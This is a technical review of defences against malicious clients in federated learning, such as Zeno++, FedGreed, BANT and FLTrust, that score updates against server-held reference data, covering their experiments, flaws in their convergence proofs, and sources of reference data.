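- It replaces the fall in loss by the approximation $\gamma \langle v, g \rangle$, where $\langle v, g \rangle$ is the inner product, a sum of products that is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction. This saves evaluating the loss for every update.
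- It accepts the update if $\gamma \langle v, g \rangle - \rho\|g\|^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$, a fixed threshold that requires no other updates for comparison.
- It recomputes $v$ only when idle or after every $k$ accepted updates.

Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, the test is really a limit on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta \;\ge\; \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\|v\|^2} .$$

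With the paper's experimental settings ($\gamma = 0.1$, $\rho = 0.002$, $\epsilon = 0.1$), the right side is −0.005 when $v$ has length 2, so the server accepts roughly half of all directions. In the worked example, the server shortens an attacker's update of −20 to −2 and then rejects it. But once the length of $v$ drops below about 0.31, the right side falls below −1 and the server accepts every update, including an exact reversal. Attackers can then push the model away from the minimum until $v$ grows long enough for the test to work again.

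Zeno++ makes a more realistic assumption about the reference data than Zeno. The reference set may be fixed and may differ from the training data, provided that the expected squared difference between their gradients stays below some $V_3$. In any run that accepts updates, this difference leaves an error of the order of $V_3$. The convergence theorem suggests that a small enough step size $\gamma$ makes this error vanish, but it also requires $\rho$ to shrink more slowly than $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ gets smaller, $\rho/\gamma$ therefore grows until no angle can satisfy the test and the server rejects every update.

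Xie and colleagues tested Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and kept 2,500 of the 50,000 training images as reference data. Four or eight clients attacked by sending their gradient multiplied by −10. Training was only slightly slower with four attackers than with none, and it still made reasonable progress with eight, though more slowly. However, the server rejected about half of the honest updates. Kardam, an earlier filter for asynchronous training, rejected nearly 99% of them.

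A model trained on the 2,500 reference images alone did clearly worse than Zeno++. An operator should ask for this comparison for any defence that uses reference data, because a defence that can't beat a model trained only on that data gets nothing useful from the clients.

### Doing without a bound on malicious clients

Two methods from 2025 try to remove the parameter $b$. Both evaluate each client's complete model on the reference data and use the losses to determine how many clients to keep.

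Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, sort the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The method starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, assigns each client to the nearer centre, and averages the models in the low-loss group. In tests with ten clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 67.0% without an attack and at least 64.9% when five clients attacked with wrong labels, reversed updates or random noise. MultiKrum did equally well on CIFAR-10 when given the true number of malicious clients, but on MNIST with wrong labels it reached only 49.8%, compared with 98.4% for clustering.

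All clients in these tests held IID data, the reference examples came from the standard test set, and the malicious clients acted independently. Colluding clients could probably defeat the clustering easily. Suppose three honest models have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and a malicious one has a loss of 3. Clustering these four into two groups would separate the malicious model from the honest ones. But if a second malicious client submits a useless model with a loss of 1,000, the clustering would put that model in one group and the other four models in the second.

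*FedGreed*, by Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), avoids this problem. The server starts with the model that has the lowest reference loss, then averages in the next-best models one at a time, as long as each addition lowers the average's reference loss. The result is always at least as good on the reference data as the best honest client's model. *FedGreed* also notes that the clustering method's theoretical guarantee needs a lower bound on the number of honest clients, so clustering works without that bound only in practice.

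The tests of FedGreed used non-IID data, with up to eight of ten clients malicious. When the clients' data differed mildly and eight clients trained on wrong labels, FedGreed reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, while MultiKrum reached 32.4%. With strongly skewed data, FedGreed could fail. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, its accuracy fell to 19.4% when three clients added random noise, while the median reached 64.8% and MultiKrum 79.8%, both without reference data.

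That failure comes from judging clients individually, not from biased reference data, since the server held half of the standard test set. A client that has seen mostly shoes and bags produces a model that does badly on ten kinds of clothing, even though averaging it with the other honest models would help. Kritharakis and colleagues give a similar explanation, that with extreme skew even the best single client makes little progress on the reference loss, and a malicious model can score just as well. They call this vulnerability rare, but strongly skewed data are common in federated learning, and FedGreed's accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% in all six tests that combined strong skew with noise on CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST.

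### Trust scores with memory

An honest update can also raise the reference loss by bad luck, since each client trains on a random selection of its examples. Molodtsov and colleagues therefore carry trust over from earlier rounds. Their method, BANT, gives client $i$ the weight

$$\omega_i^t = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the fall in reference loss from the client's update, or zero if the loss rises. Suppose two clients each have a weight of 0.5, and in the next round one lowers the loss by 0.38 and the other by only 0.02. On that round alone their weights would be 0.95 and 0.05. With $\beta = 0.5$ they become 0.725 and 0.275.

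Memory of past rounds protects an honest client after a poor round, but it also protects a malicious client that has behaved well so far. In each round, BANT limits the damage by ignoring any update that raises the reference loss, whatever the client's record. An attacker with a good record can still get full weight for an update that slightly lowers the reference loss but harms the model in ways that loss doesn't measure.

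One variant, AutoBANT, searches for the weights that give the *combined* model the lowest reference loss. In principle, this solves FedGreed's problem with clients whose updates are useful only together. Another variant, SimBANT, weights clients by how closely their models' predictions on the reference data match those of a model the server trained itself.

The proofs for BANT and AutoBANT require only one honest client and no bound on the others. BANT's proof covers only convex losses, which excludes neural networks. Both proofs fix the gap in Zeno's with an error term that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of reference examples. A separate term, for differences among the clients' and server's data, doesn't shrink with $N$. Collecting more reference data from the same unrepresentative source therefore reduces the noise but not the bias.

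Molodtsov and colleagues' most realistic experiment used private heart recordings (ECGs) from five hospitals, with 10,000 to 20,000 recordings each. The 100 reference examples came from PTB-XL, a public ECG dataset, so the server didn't need reference data from the hospitals. They measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. For atrial fibrillation, BANT scored 0.953 without an attack and at least 0.946 under all four attacks, including one with four of the five hospitals malicious. AutoBANT was less stable and fell to 0.790 when three hospitals used wrong labels.

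In that wrong-label test, Zeno scored 0.014 and BANT scored 0.956. *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi involved in the work, highlights this contrast. The comparison is unfair because Molodtsov and colleagues set Zeno to discard two updates when three were malicious, which violates Zeno's own condition. The result shows how badly Zeno fails when the operator underestimates the number of malicious updates, but it is weak evidence of which method scores updates better. A test with two malicious hospitals is more informative because Zeno's setting was correct. The attackers in that test disguised their updates by keeping them within the normal spread, and Zeno scored 0.010 against BANT's 0.947.

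BANT still gives no weight to honest updates that raise the reference loss, as they often do when data are strongly non-IID. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, therefore judge each update relative to the others in its round. They measure the update's change in accuracy on 1,000 reference examples, subtract the round's median change, divide by a robust estimate of the spread, and reject the update if the result is below −3.5. An update must also point in roughly the same direction as the coordinate-wise median and not be unusually long. The server averages the remaining updates with a trimmed mean, weighted by trust scores that carry over between rounds.

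The experiment simulated 50 MNIST clients, ten of which trained on wrong labels, and drew ten clients per round. With moderately skewed data, the method rejected 95.8% of malicious updates, kept 90.3% of honest ones, and reached 98.4% accuracy. With strongly skewed data, it rejected 88.6% of malicious updates, kept 76.9% of honest ones, and reached 95.3% accuracy.

Simpler versions were at least as accurate. Under strong skew, weighting clients by trust without rejecting anyone gave 96.4%, and weighting them by the current round's score alone, with no memory, gave 96.5%. These experiments don't show that memory helps, at least against attackers who behave the same way in every round. An unweighted trimmed mean reached only 89.4%, but it removed just one value from each end, and about 65% of ten-client draws from this population contain two or more malicious clients.

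Comparing updates with their peers also reintroduces the need for an honest majority. If most clients in a round are malicious, their updates determine the median change in accuracy, and an honest update may look abnormal. An operator who collected reference data to guard against a malicious majority would gain little from this method.

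## Scoring updates by comparison with the server's own update

Testing updates on the reference data takes one pass over the data per client. The server can instead train on the reference data itself, as if it were a client, and compare the result with each client's update. This takes one extra training run per round, regardless of the number of clients. Zeno++ already used this comparison for its angle test. The reference data no longer have to be good enough to measure small changes in loss accurately, but the update computed from them has to point in roughly the right direction.

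### Cao and Lai's distance filter

Cao and Lai (2018), in *Robust Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, filter updates by distance. Their clients send gradients, which the server subtracts. In each round the server does the following:

1. It computes a gradient $g_0$ from a small, fixed set of clean examples.
2. It accepts a client's gradient $g_j$ if $\|g_j - g_0\| \le \xi \|g_0\|$, where $\xi$ is a constant that the operator chooses.
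3. It averages the accepted gradients together with $g_0$ and moves the model against that average.

If $\xi$ is below 1, the test limits both the length and the direction of a gradient. At $\xi = 0.975$, the value in the 2018 paper, an accepted gradient is at most 1.975 times as long as $g_0$ and at most about 77° away from it. A reversed copy of $g_0$ lies at a distance of $2\|g_0\|$, so the server rejects it. The filter needs no bound on the number of malicious clients.

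Cao and Lai tested the filter more fully in a longer version, *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2019). In a regression task with 20 parameters, 90 of 100 clients sent reversed or random gradients. A median-based rule failed, while the filter converged and did better than training on the clean examples alone. With 60 clients sending reversed gradients, the filter needed 140 rounds to reach a loss that training on the clean data alone reached in 300. The filter also beat Zeno at telling two kinds of image apart, but Zeno averaged only five updates in that test, although 20 clients were honest. When it averaged 20, the two did about equally well.

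The filter speeds up training, but a short calculation shows that it may not improve the final model. Every accepted gradient lies within $\xi\|g_0\|$ of $g_0$, so their average $G$ does too, and therefore

$$\langle G, g_0 \rangle \ge (1-\xi)\|g_0\|^2 .$$

If $\xi < 1$ and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the reference loss, whatever the clients send. Training can then converge only to a point where $g_0 = 0$. If the reference loss has a single minimum, that point is the model that training on the reference data alone would produce.

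Suppose a model has one parameter $x$, the clients' loss is $x^2/2$, the reference loss is $(x-0.3)^2/2$, and $\xi = 0.5$. At $x = 2$ the honest gradient is 2 and the reference gradient is 1.7, so the server accepts the honest clients. Once $x$ falls below 0.9, the difference of 0.3 is more than half the reference gradient, and the server rejects them all. It then uses only its own gradient, which takes $x$ to 0.3 instead of 0, the minimum of the clients' loss.

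### How FLTrust weights updates

FLTrust, whose first author is a different Cao, compares directions instead of distances and weights updates instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. Cao and colleagues define a round as follows:

1. The server trains the current model on the reference data in the same way as a client would. The change in parameters is the reference update $g_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine of the angle between the client's update and $g_0$, with negative values set to zero:

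$$TS_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\langle g_i, g_0 \rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right).$$

3. It rescales every update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their scores, and adds the result to the model after multiplying it by the step size:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j} \sum_i TS_i \, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|} \, g_i .$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and $g_0 = (1, 0)$. Four clients respond, one of them malicious.

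| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.89 | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Honest | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | −1.00 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Honest, unusual data | (−0.2, 1) | −0.20 | 0 | (−0.20, 0.98) |

The weighted sum of the first two rescaled updates is (1.16, 0.88), and dividing by the total score of 1.49 gives about (0.78, 0.59). A plain average of all four original updates would be (−1.9, 0.7), which moves the first parameter the wrong way. The average of the three honest updates is (0.8, 0.93). FLTrust nearly matches this average in the first parameter but loses about a third of the movement in the second, because it excludes the unusual client's update. If that client's data always differ in this way, the data will never influence the model.

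Given the same updates, Cao and Lai's filter with $\xi = 0.975$ would reject (2, 1), which is 1.41 away from $g_0$, and accept (0.6, 0.8), which is 0.89 away, even though (2, 1) points closer to the direction of $g_0$. FLTrust avoids this because an update's length doesn't affect its score.

However, the score depends only on the angle to $g_0$. A malicious client that sends (0.6, −0.8) gets the same score as the honest client that sent (0.6, 0.8). If the attacker in the example sends this instead of (−10, 0), the result becomes about (0.73, 0.19). The model still moves in the direction of the reference update, but the second parameter loses most of the movement that the honest updates would have given it.

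### The 2020 experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on five image tasks and one task that recognises physical activity from smartphone sensors. There were usually 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and the server had 100 reference examples drawn at random from the clients' own clean data. The data were non-IID in every task except one version of MNIST. They gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients, which favoured those methods. In each round, every client took only one training step, on a small batch of examples.

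The table gives test error rates. In each cell, the first number is the error without an attack and the second is the highest error under four untargeted attacks: one that uses wrong labels, one designed for Krum, one for the trimmed mean and median, and one for FLTrust.

| Task | Plain average | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
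| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.10 / 0.91 | 0.06 / 0.23 | 0.06 / 0.90 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.14 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.90 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.25 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.20 |
| Smartphone activity | 0.03 / 0.32 | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.04 / 0.36 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 0.10 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.95 | 0.10 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.13 |

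FLTrust had the lowest error under attack in every task, and no attack raised its error by more than 0.03. It also reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked. In a separate backdoor test, the attack's success rate against FLTrust never exceeded 3%, while on CIFAR-10 it reached 96% against both the trimmed mean and the median.

The attack designed for FLTrust is weaker evidence of the method's robustness than it appears. The attacker knows $g_0$ and every honest update, and searches for malicious updates that push the aggregate as far as possible against its normal direction. The search starts from the trimmed-mean attack and changes each malicious update in 100 small steps, each along a random direction. The MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters, so 100 random directions cover very little of the space. In all six tasks, FLTrust had the same error, to two decimals, under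 this attack as under the trimmed-mean attack. The results therefore show that FLTrust resisted this search, but not how it would do against a better one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

Cao and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients. On non-IID MNIST, FLTrust's error stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack until 90% of clients were malicious. Krum failed at 10% under the attack designed for it, and the trimmed mean and median had errors above 0.85 at 40%. But elsewhere in the paper they report lower limits for FLTrust under the attack designed for it, roughly 40% to 60% depending on the task. The lower range is a safer guide for operators, since a capable attacker will take the defence into account.

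All of these results used reference data that matched the clients' data. *XFED* (2026) found that FLTrust stopped earlier attacks under a mild bias but was highly sensitive to the mix of classes in the reference data.

FLTrust excludes only updates whose cosine with the server's update is zero or negative, so a malicious update with a low positive score still counts. If half of the clients were malicious and scored 0.2, while the honest ones scored 0.4, the attackers would still hold a third of the total weight, compared with half under equal weighting.

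### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on non-IID MNIST, removing or changing one part of it at a time. The table again gives error rates. The last column is for the backdoor attack, in which malicious clients make their updates 100 times longer.

| Version | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust | Backdoor attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Reference data alone | 0.21 | – | – |
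| Reference update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Rescaling is essential against very long updates but made little difference otherwise. Cao and colleagues also lengthen short updates because they consider these more likely to come from honest clients. The last row suggests that lengthening them hardly matters, since the version that only shortened updates did almost as well.

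Keeping negative scores was harmful even without an attack because the formula divides by the total score, which negative scores can bring close to zero. Multiplying by a negative score does no damage itself, since a reversed update has a score of −1 and the multiplication turns it the right way round. In the four-client example, the total would fall from 1.49 to 0.30 and the result would be about (7.4, 2.3), more than seven times as long as $g_0$. If one more client sent (−10, 0), the total would become negative and the update would point backwards.

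Including the reference update $g_0$ in the average, as Cao and Lai do, raised the error slightly in most tests, but raised it to 0.94 under the attack designed for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues suggest that the reference update, which has a score of 1, takes weight away from honest clients whose data are more varied. This may explain the small increases but not the error of 0.94, because extra weight on $g_0$ should make it harder for an attacker to turn the average away from $g_0$.

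The most important comparison is between 0.21 for the reference data alone and 0.05 for FLTrust, because it shows that honest clients improved the final model. They could not do so in the one-parameter example. As in that example, FLTrust's combined update always lies within 90° of $g_0$, so small enough steps lower the reference loss. But a network with more than 100,000 parameters can fit 100 images in many ways, and the honest updates probably lead it to one that also works on other images. The 100 images alone could not single out such a fit.

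Instead of computing trust scores, *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) corrects each update according to how far it diverges from the reference direction. It reports better accuracy than FLTrust. However, its tests on CIFAR-100 used 2,000 to 6,000 reference images (4% to 12% of the standard training set), so an operator with only 100 examples can't assume the same advantage.

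### Checking the convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem for an arbitrary number of malicious clients. It assumes that the expected loss $F$ is $\mu$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction and so has a single minimum $w^*$. The curvature is also at most $L$. The reference data and every client's data must be independent draws from the same distribution. These assumptions exclude both neural networks and non-IID data, although most of the experiments used both. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the theorem gives

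$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le (1-\rho)^t \|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho},$$

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right),$$

where $w^t$ is the model after $t$ rounds and $\alpha$ is the step size. The first term is the initial error, which should fade over time, and the second is the error that remains. The size of the remaining error depends on

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1 \sqrt{\frac{2\,(d \log 6 + \log(3/\delta))}{|D_0|}},$$

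where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ is the number of reference examples and $\sigma_1$ measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. $\Delta_2$ is a similar quantity that also shrinks as the reference set grows.

$\Delta_1$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. With $d = 100{,}000$ parameters and $|D_0| = 100$ examples, it is about $60\sigma_1$, and halving it requires four times as many examples. The bound does not depend on the number of honest clients.

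The initial error fades only if $\rho$ is positive, and the proof never achieves this. The square root in $\rho$ comes from a lemma about one step of ordinary gradient descent, which sets the step size to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$. At that step size, $2\alpha L$ equals $\mu/L$. If $r = \mu/L$, which lies between 0 and 1, then

$$\rho = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{r^2}{4}} - r - 24\alpha\Delta_2 \;\le\; \frac{r^2}{4} - r \;<\; 0 .$$

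So $\rho$ is negative for every loss the theorem covers, even with unlimited reference data. At $r = 0.1$, the factor $1 - \rho$ is at least 1.099, and over 100 rounds it multiplies the initial error by about 12,000.

The bound on the error grows at every positive step size. For a general step size $\alpha$, the lemma's square root becomes $\sqrt{1 - \alpha\mu + \alpha^2L^2}$, which is at least $1 - \alpha L/2$. Adding $2\alpha L$ gives at least $1 + 3\alpha L/2$, which is greater than 1.

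The theorem doesn't include the lemma's condition on $\alpha$, so read literally, it allows $\alpha = 0$. In that case $\rho$ is positive and the remaining error is zero, so the theorem would imply that the model converges to the optimum even though it never changes.

The problem begins with an earlier lemma, which bounds the error of the aggregated gradient:

$$\|g - \nabla F\| \le 3\|g_0 - \nabla F\| + 2\|\nabla F\| .$$

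Even if $g_0$ is perfect, this allows an error twice as long as the true gradient, which is enough to reverse it. Cao and Lai prove a similar lemma with $1+\xi$ in place of 3 and $\xi$ in place of 2. Their theorem can give convergence only if $\xi$ is below $\mu/(2L)$, and therefore below one half. In the 2019 regression test, the largest curvature was 100 times the smallest, so the theorem applies only if $\xi < 0.005$, but the test used 0.267. The earlier calculation better explains the filter's good performance there, because it works for any $\xi$ below 1 if the steps are small enough.

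### When every client is malicious

No such calculation rescues FLTrust's theorem, because FLTrust itself can fail when all clients are malicious. Suppose the loss is $\|w\|^2/2$ and the reference update is exactly right, so that it points straight at the minimum. All clients send the same update, almost perpendicular to $g_0$, with a small positive cosine $\varepsilon$. Their scores are tiny, but FLTrust divides by the total score, so the combined update is still as long as $g_0$. One round multiplies the distance from the minimum by

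$$\sqrt{1 - 2\alpha\varepsilon + \alpha^2},$$

which is greater than 1 whenever $\varepsilon < \alpha/2$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the distance grows by 0.4% per round and is about seven times as large after 500 rounds. Training on the reference data alone would have reached the minimum.

A single honest client can prevent this. Suppose one honest update points exactly along $g_0$ and nine malicious ones have a cosine of $c$. The part of the combined update that lies along $g_0$ is then

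$$\frac{1 + 9c^2}{1 + 9c}$$

times the length of $g_0$. The attackers do best at $c \approx 0.24$, where this is 0.48. If they choose a smaller cosine, they lose weight to the honest client, and if they choose a larger one, they help the model along $g_0$. This is a plausible reason why FLTrust withstood very large malicious shares in experiments. It depends on the honest client agreeing with the reference update, which becomes less likely when the data are non-IID.

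### The limit on guarantees for any number of malicious clients

A guarantee that covers any number of malicious clients must hold even when every client is malicious. The clients could all send zeros, leaving the server with only its reference data. So no aggregation rule can guarantee a smaller error than the best method that uses the reference data alone. A poorly designed rule can do worse, as the perpendicular attack on FLTrust shows.

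Cao and Lai acknowledge that their bound is no tighter than the one for clean data alone, because it must also hold when every client is malicious. Zhao and Wan point out that earlier filters have an error of the order of $\sqrt{d/N_A}$, where $N_A$ is the number of clean examples, which is hardly better than ignoring the clients. This limit applies to worst-case guarantees, so it does not contradict FLTrust's much better results when some clients are honest.

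A second version of Cao and Lai's filter gives a stronger guarantee, but the operator has to assume a bound $p$ on the number of malicious clients out of $m$. The server keeps only the $m - p$ accepted gradients closest to $g_0$, which can discard honest gradients when $p$ exceeds the actual number of malicious clients. With 60 clients reversing their gradients and $p$ set to 75, the second version used only 25 gradients per round and took 174 rounds, compared with 140 for the first version.

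The proof that this version is more accurate also has a gap. It assumes that any malicious gradient the server keeps is at least as close to the true gradient as the worst honest one. But the server measures distance from $g_0$, so error in the reference data can still affect the result. Suppose the true gradient is 10, $g_0$ is 11 and an honest client sends 10.1. A malicious client that sends 11.8 is closer to $g_0$ and can replace the honest client, although its error is 1.8 instead of 0.1.

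Regatti, Chen and Gupta (2020) restrict the attack instead. In *ByGARS*, the server weights the clients' gradients by reputation scores computed from its reference data. They prove convergence for any number of malicious clients and a strongly convex loss, but only against "multiplicative noise", where an attacker may multiply its gradient by a random factor but may not send an arbitrary vector. The theorem does not cover the perpendicular attack, for example.

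A newer theorem avoids several of these problems. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, combine a reference gradient with the trust weights of BANT, which carry over from round to round. They mainly study how to compress the gradients, but their analysis also covers uncompressed ones. If a client sends $u_i$ and the step size is $\gamma$, its score is

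$$\theta_i = \langle g_0, u_i \rangle - \frac{L\gamma}{2}\|u_i\|^2 ,$$

where $L$ now bounds the curvature of the reference loss. The server ignores any client whose score is zero or negative. A positive score ensures that the client's gradient, applied alone, would lower the reference loss. This stops the perpendicular attack, since in that example the score is positive only if $\varepsilon > \gamma/2$, exactly the condition under which the model gets closer to the minimum. If no client has a positive score, the server leaves the model unchanged.

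The theorem requires at least one honest client but not a convex loss. It measures the quality of the reference data with two numbers, $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1 < 1$, such that

$$\|g_0 - \nabla f\|^2 \le \eta_0 + \eta_1\|\nabla f\|^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the average loss of the honest clients. If $h$ of $n$ clients are honest, then without compression the average of $\|\nabla f\|^2$ over $T$ rounds is at most

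$$\frac{4n\Delta_0}{\gamma\beta h(1-\eta_1)T} + \frac{2\eta_0}{1-\eta_1} + \frac{2L\gamma\delta_1}{1-\eta_1},$$

with high probability for a sufficiently small step size. $\Delta_0$ is how far the initial reference loss lies above its minimum, $\beta$ sets how quickly the weights change, and $\delta_1$ measures how much honest clients disagree. The first term disappears with more rounds, but if 10 of 100 clients are honest, this takes ten times as long as if all are. The third term shrinks with the step size. The second term depends only on the reference data, and neither more rounds nor more honest clients reduce it.

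The server could achieve a bound at least as small as that remaining term by using the reference data alone. If it ignored the clients and trained until $g_0 = 0$, the definition of $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ would give $\|\nabla f\|^2 \le \eta_0/(1-\eta_1)$, which is half the second term.

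## Obtaining reference data and keeping them clean

Zeno, FLTrust and their relatives all need reference data that somebody has already collected. Researchers can set aside part of the clients' data for their experiments, but the operator of a real server has to look elsewhere. The main options are:

| Source | Who the operator must trust | Cost of labels | Conflict with keeping data private |
|---|---|---|---|
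| Staff who write and label examples | The staff | Minutes for digits, days for diagnoses | None |
| Public data | The publisher and its contributors | Usually none | None |
| Data kept from earlier training | Whoever supplied those data | Already paid | None, if the operator may still hold them |
| Selected clients | Those clients | None if labels come from normal use | Direct, unless secure hardware hides the data |
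| Third-party auditor | The auditor and its data source | Falls on the auditor | The auditor sees clients' updates |
| Synthetic examples | The generator's developer and its training data | Low, but someone should check them | None |

### Writing and labelling examples by hand

Cao and colleagues consider it "often affordable" for an operator to collect and label 100 examples by hand. Mai, Yan and Pang (2024), whose *RFLPA* combines FLTrust's scoring with secure aggregation, consider 200 examples affordable for most organisations. Neither paper gives a price, which depends on the task. If a digit takes five seconds to label and a tissue image takes a pathologist five minutes, 100 digits take about eight minutes and 100 tissue images take more than eight hours.

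A group of hospitals can still easily afford eight hours of a pathologist's time. Getting images that the server is allowed to hold is harder. Cao and colleagues skipped this step in their medical experiment by taking the 100 reference images from the same pool of 4,000 cancer-tissue images as the clients' data. They divided the rest among 40 clients, so the "small" reference set was about as large as one client's entire dataset.

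Labels for bank loans cost nothing, since borrowers eventually repay or default, but that can take years. Bank staff also can't invent realistic borrowers the way they can write digits by hand. One member bank could contribute old loan records, but the other members would then have to trust that bank.

In private typing, the label is the next word the user typed. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system, notes that federated learning typically takes its labels from such user activity. These labels are free, but they are part of the private text. An operator can pay people to type, but their text, though genuine, will reflect how they write when they are being paid.

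An operator could label 100 pictures of dogs by breed much more easily, but *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), Google's announcement of the method, gives that task as an example of a problem that federated learning can't solve.

Mai and colleagues add that convergence "is guaranteed" if the reference data are representative. Their theorem uses the same formula for $\rho$ as FLTrust's and has the same flaw, so it gives an operator no extra reason to expect 200 examples to be enough.

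### What Google had on its servers

Cao and colleagues cite as a precedent that Google enlists its employees to type on Gboard to create the root dataset for next-word prediction. Google's own accounts don't support this. McMahan and Ramage don't mention employees typing, and neither does *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), the paper on the next-word model itself. The system in that paper combined updates by federated averaging, which doesn't use reference data. Google may have collected such data without reporting it, but an operator shouldn't rely on the example.

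Google did have a different kind of server-side data, snippets of text that some Gboard users had typed in Google's apps and agreed to share. The keyboard team removed personally identifiable information and trained one copy of the next-word model on about 7.5 billion of these sentences. It trained another copy by federated learning on 1.5 million phones. The table shows how often each copy's first suggestion was right.

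| Test | Trained on the server | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Shared snippets on the server | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text on users' phones | 15.0% ± 0.5 | 15.8% ± 0.3 |
| Live use | 5.76% ± 0.03 | 5.82% ± 0.03 |

A model trained on the snippets was almost as accurate as the federated one, so a few hundred of them would probably have made usable reference data. But they differed from ordinary typing. Google cut them down to short phrases, and 35% of them were typed into web pages, compared with 5% of the text on phones. The keyboard team therefore considered the phone data more representative.

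Other Gboard features had less reference data to draw on. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes how Google trained, tested and deployed a model for search suggestions without direct access to user data. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, a later overview by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), also describes raw typing as staying on each user's device.

Google's help page *Learn how Gboard gets better* describes a current way of collecting speech data that comes closer to a reference dataset. Users can volunteer recordings of up to 15 seconds (25 if they contain silence), which human reviewers may transcribe. Google deletes the recordings within 18 months. For typed text, the page describes only federated learning, which doesn't send the text to Google.

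These documents cover one company and one product, and none describes scoring individual updates against reference data. They do show that an operator can legitimately get private data by asking people for them. However, the people who agree may not be typical.

### Public data and data kept from earlier training

Public data are the cheapest option where a good match exists. In the ECG experiment by Molodtsov and colleagues, 100 recordings from a public dataset were enough to judge updates from five hospitals. But an attacker can download the same dataset. Some of the guarantees described earlier fail if the attacker knows the reference data, so the operator should at least keep secret which examples it uses.

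An operator that trained its model centrally before starting federated learning may already have suitable reference data. This approach is common, and *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes pretraining Gboard's models before training them on users' data. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested the idea in *Federated Art Chase*, a tutorial for a summer school in October 2026. They trained an image model centrally on 40,000 sketches in ten classes, such as circles, clouds and T-shirts. Ten clients with non-IID data then trained only the model's last layer for 50 rounds, while the server used FLTrust with 1,000 of the original sketches as reference data.

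Malicious clients tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small mark to some of their sketches and changing the labels. The table shows how often the backdoor worked at the end and how much of the total weight the malicious clients received.

| Malicious clients | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLTrust | Weight, plain averaging | Weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.42% | 0.47% | 0% | 0% |
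| 10% | 0.73% | 0.62% | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 21.87% | 1.76% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 31.27% | 4.02% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 54.71% | 50.20% | 100% | 100% |

FLTrust greatly reduced the backdoor's success unless every client was malicious. It never excluded a client, since all ten had positive trust scores in every round. Malicious clients kept about a quarter of the weight when they made up half of the total, and the backdoor's success rose slowly from 3.00% at round 40 to 4.02% at round 50. Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that they ran each setting only once and that their attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

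They also report that FLTrust cost no measurable accuracy, but their test could hardly have detected a loss. The model had already trained on 80% of the test images, which came from the same 50,000 sketches as the central training data. Test accuracy was 97.66% before federated learning and 97.64% after 50 rounds of plain averaging, so a defence that blocked all learning from the clients would have scored just as well.

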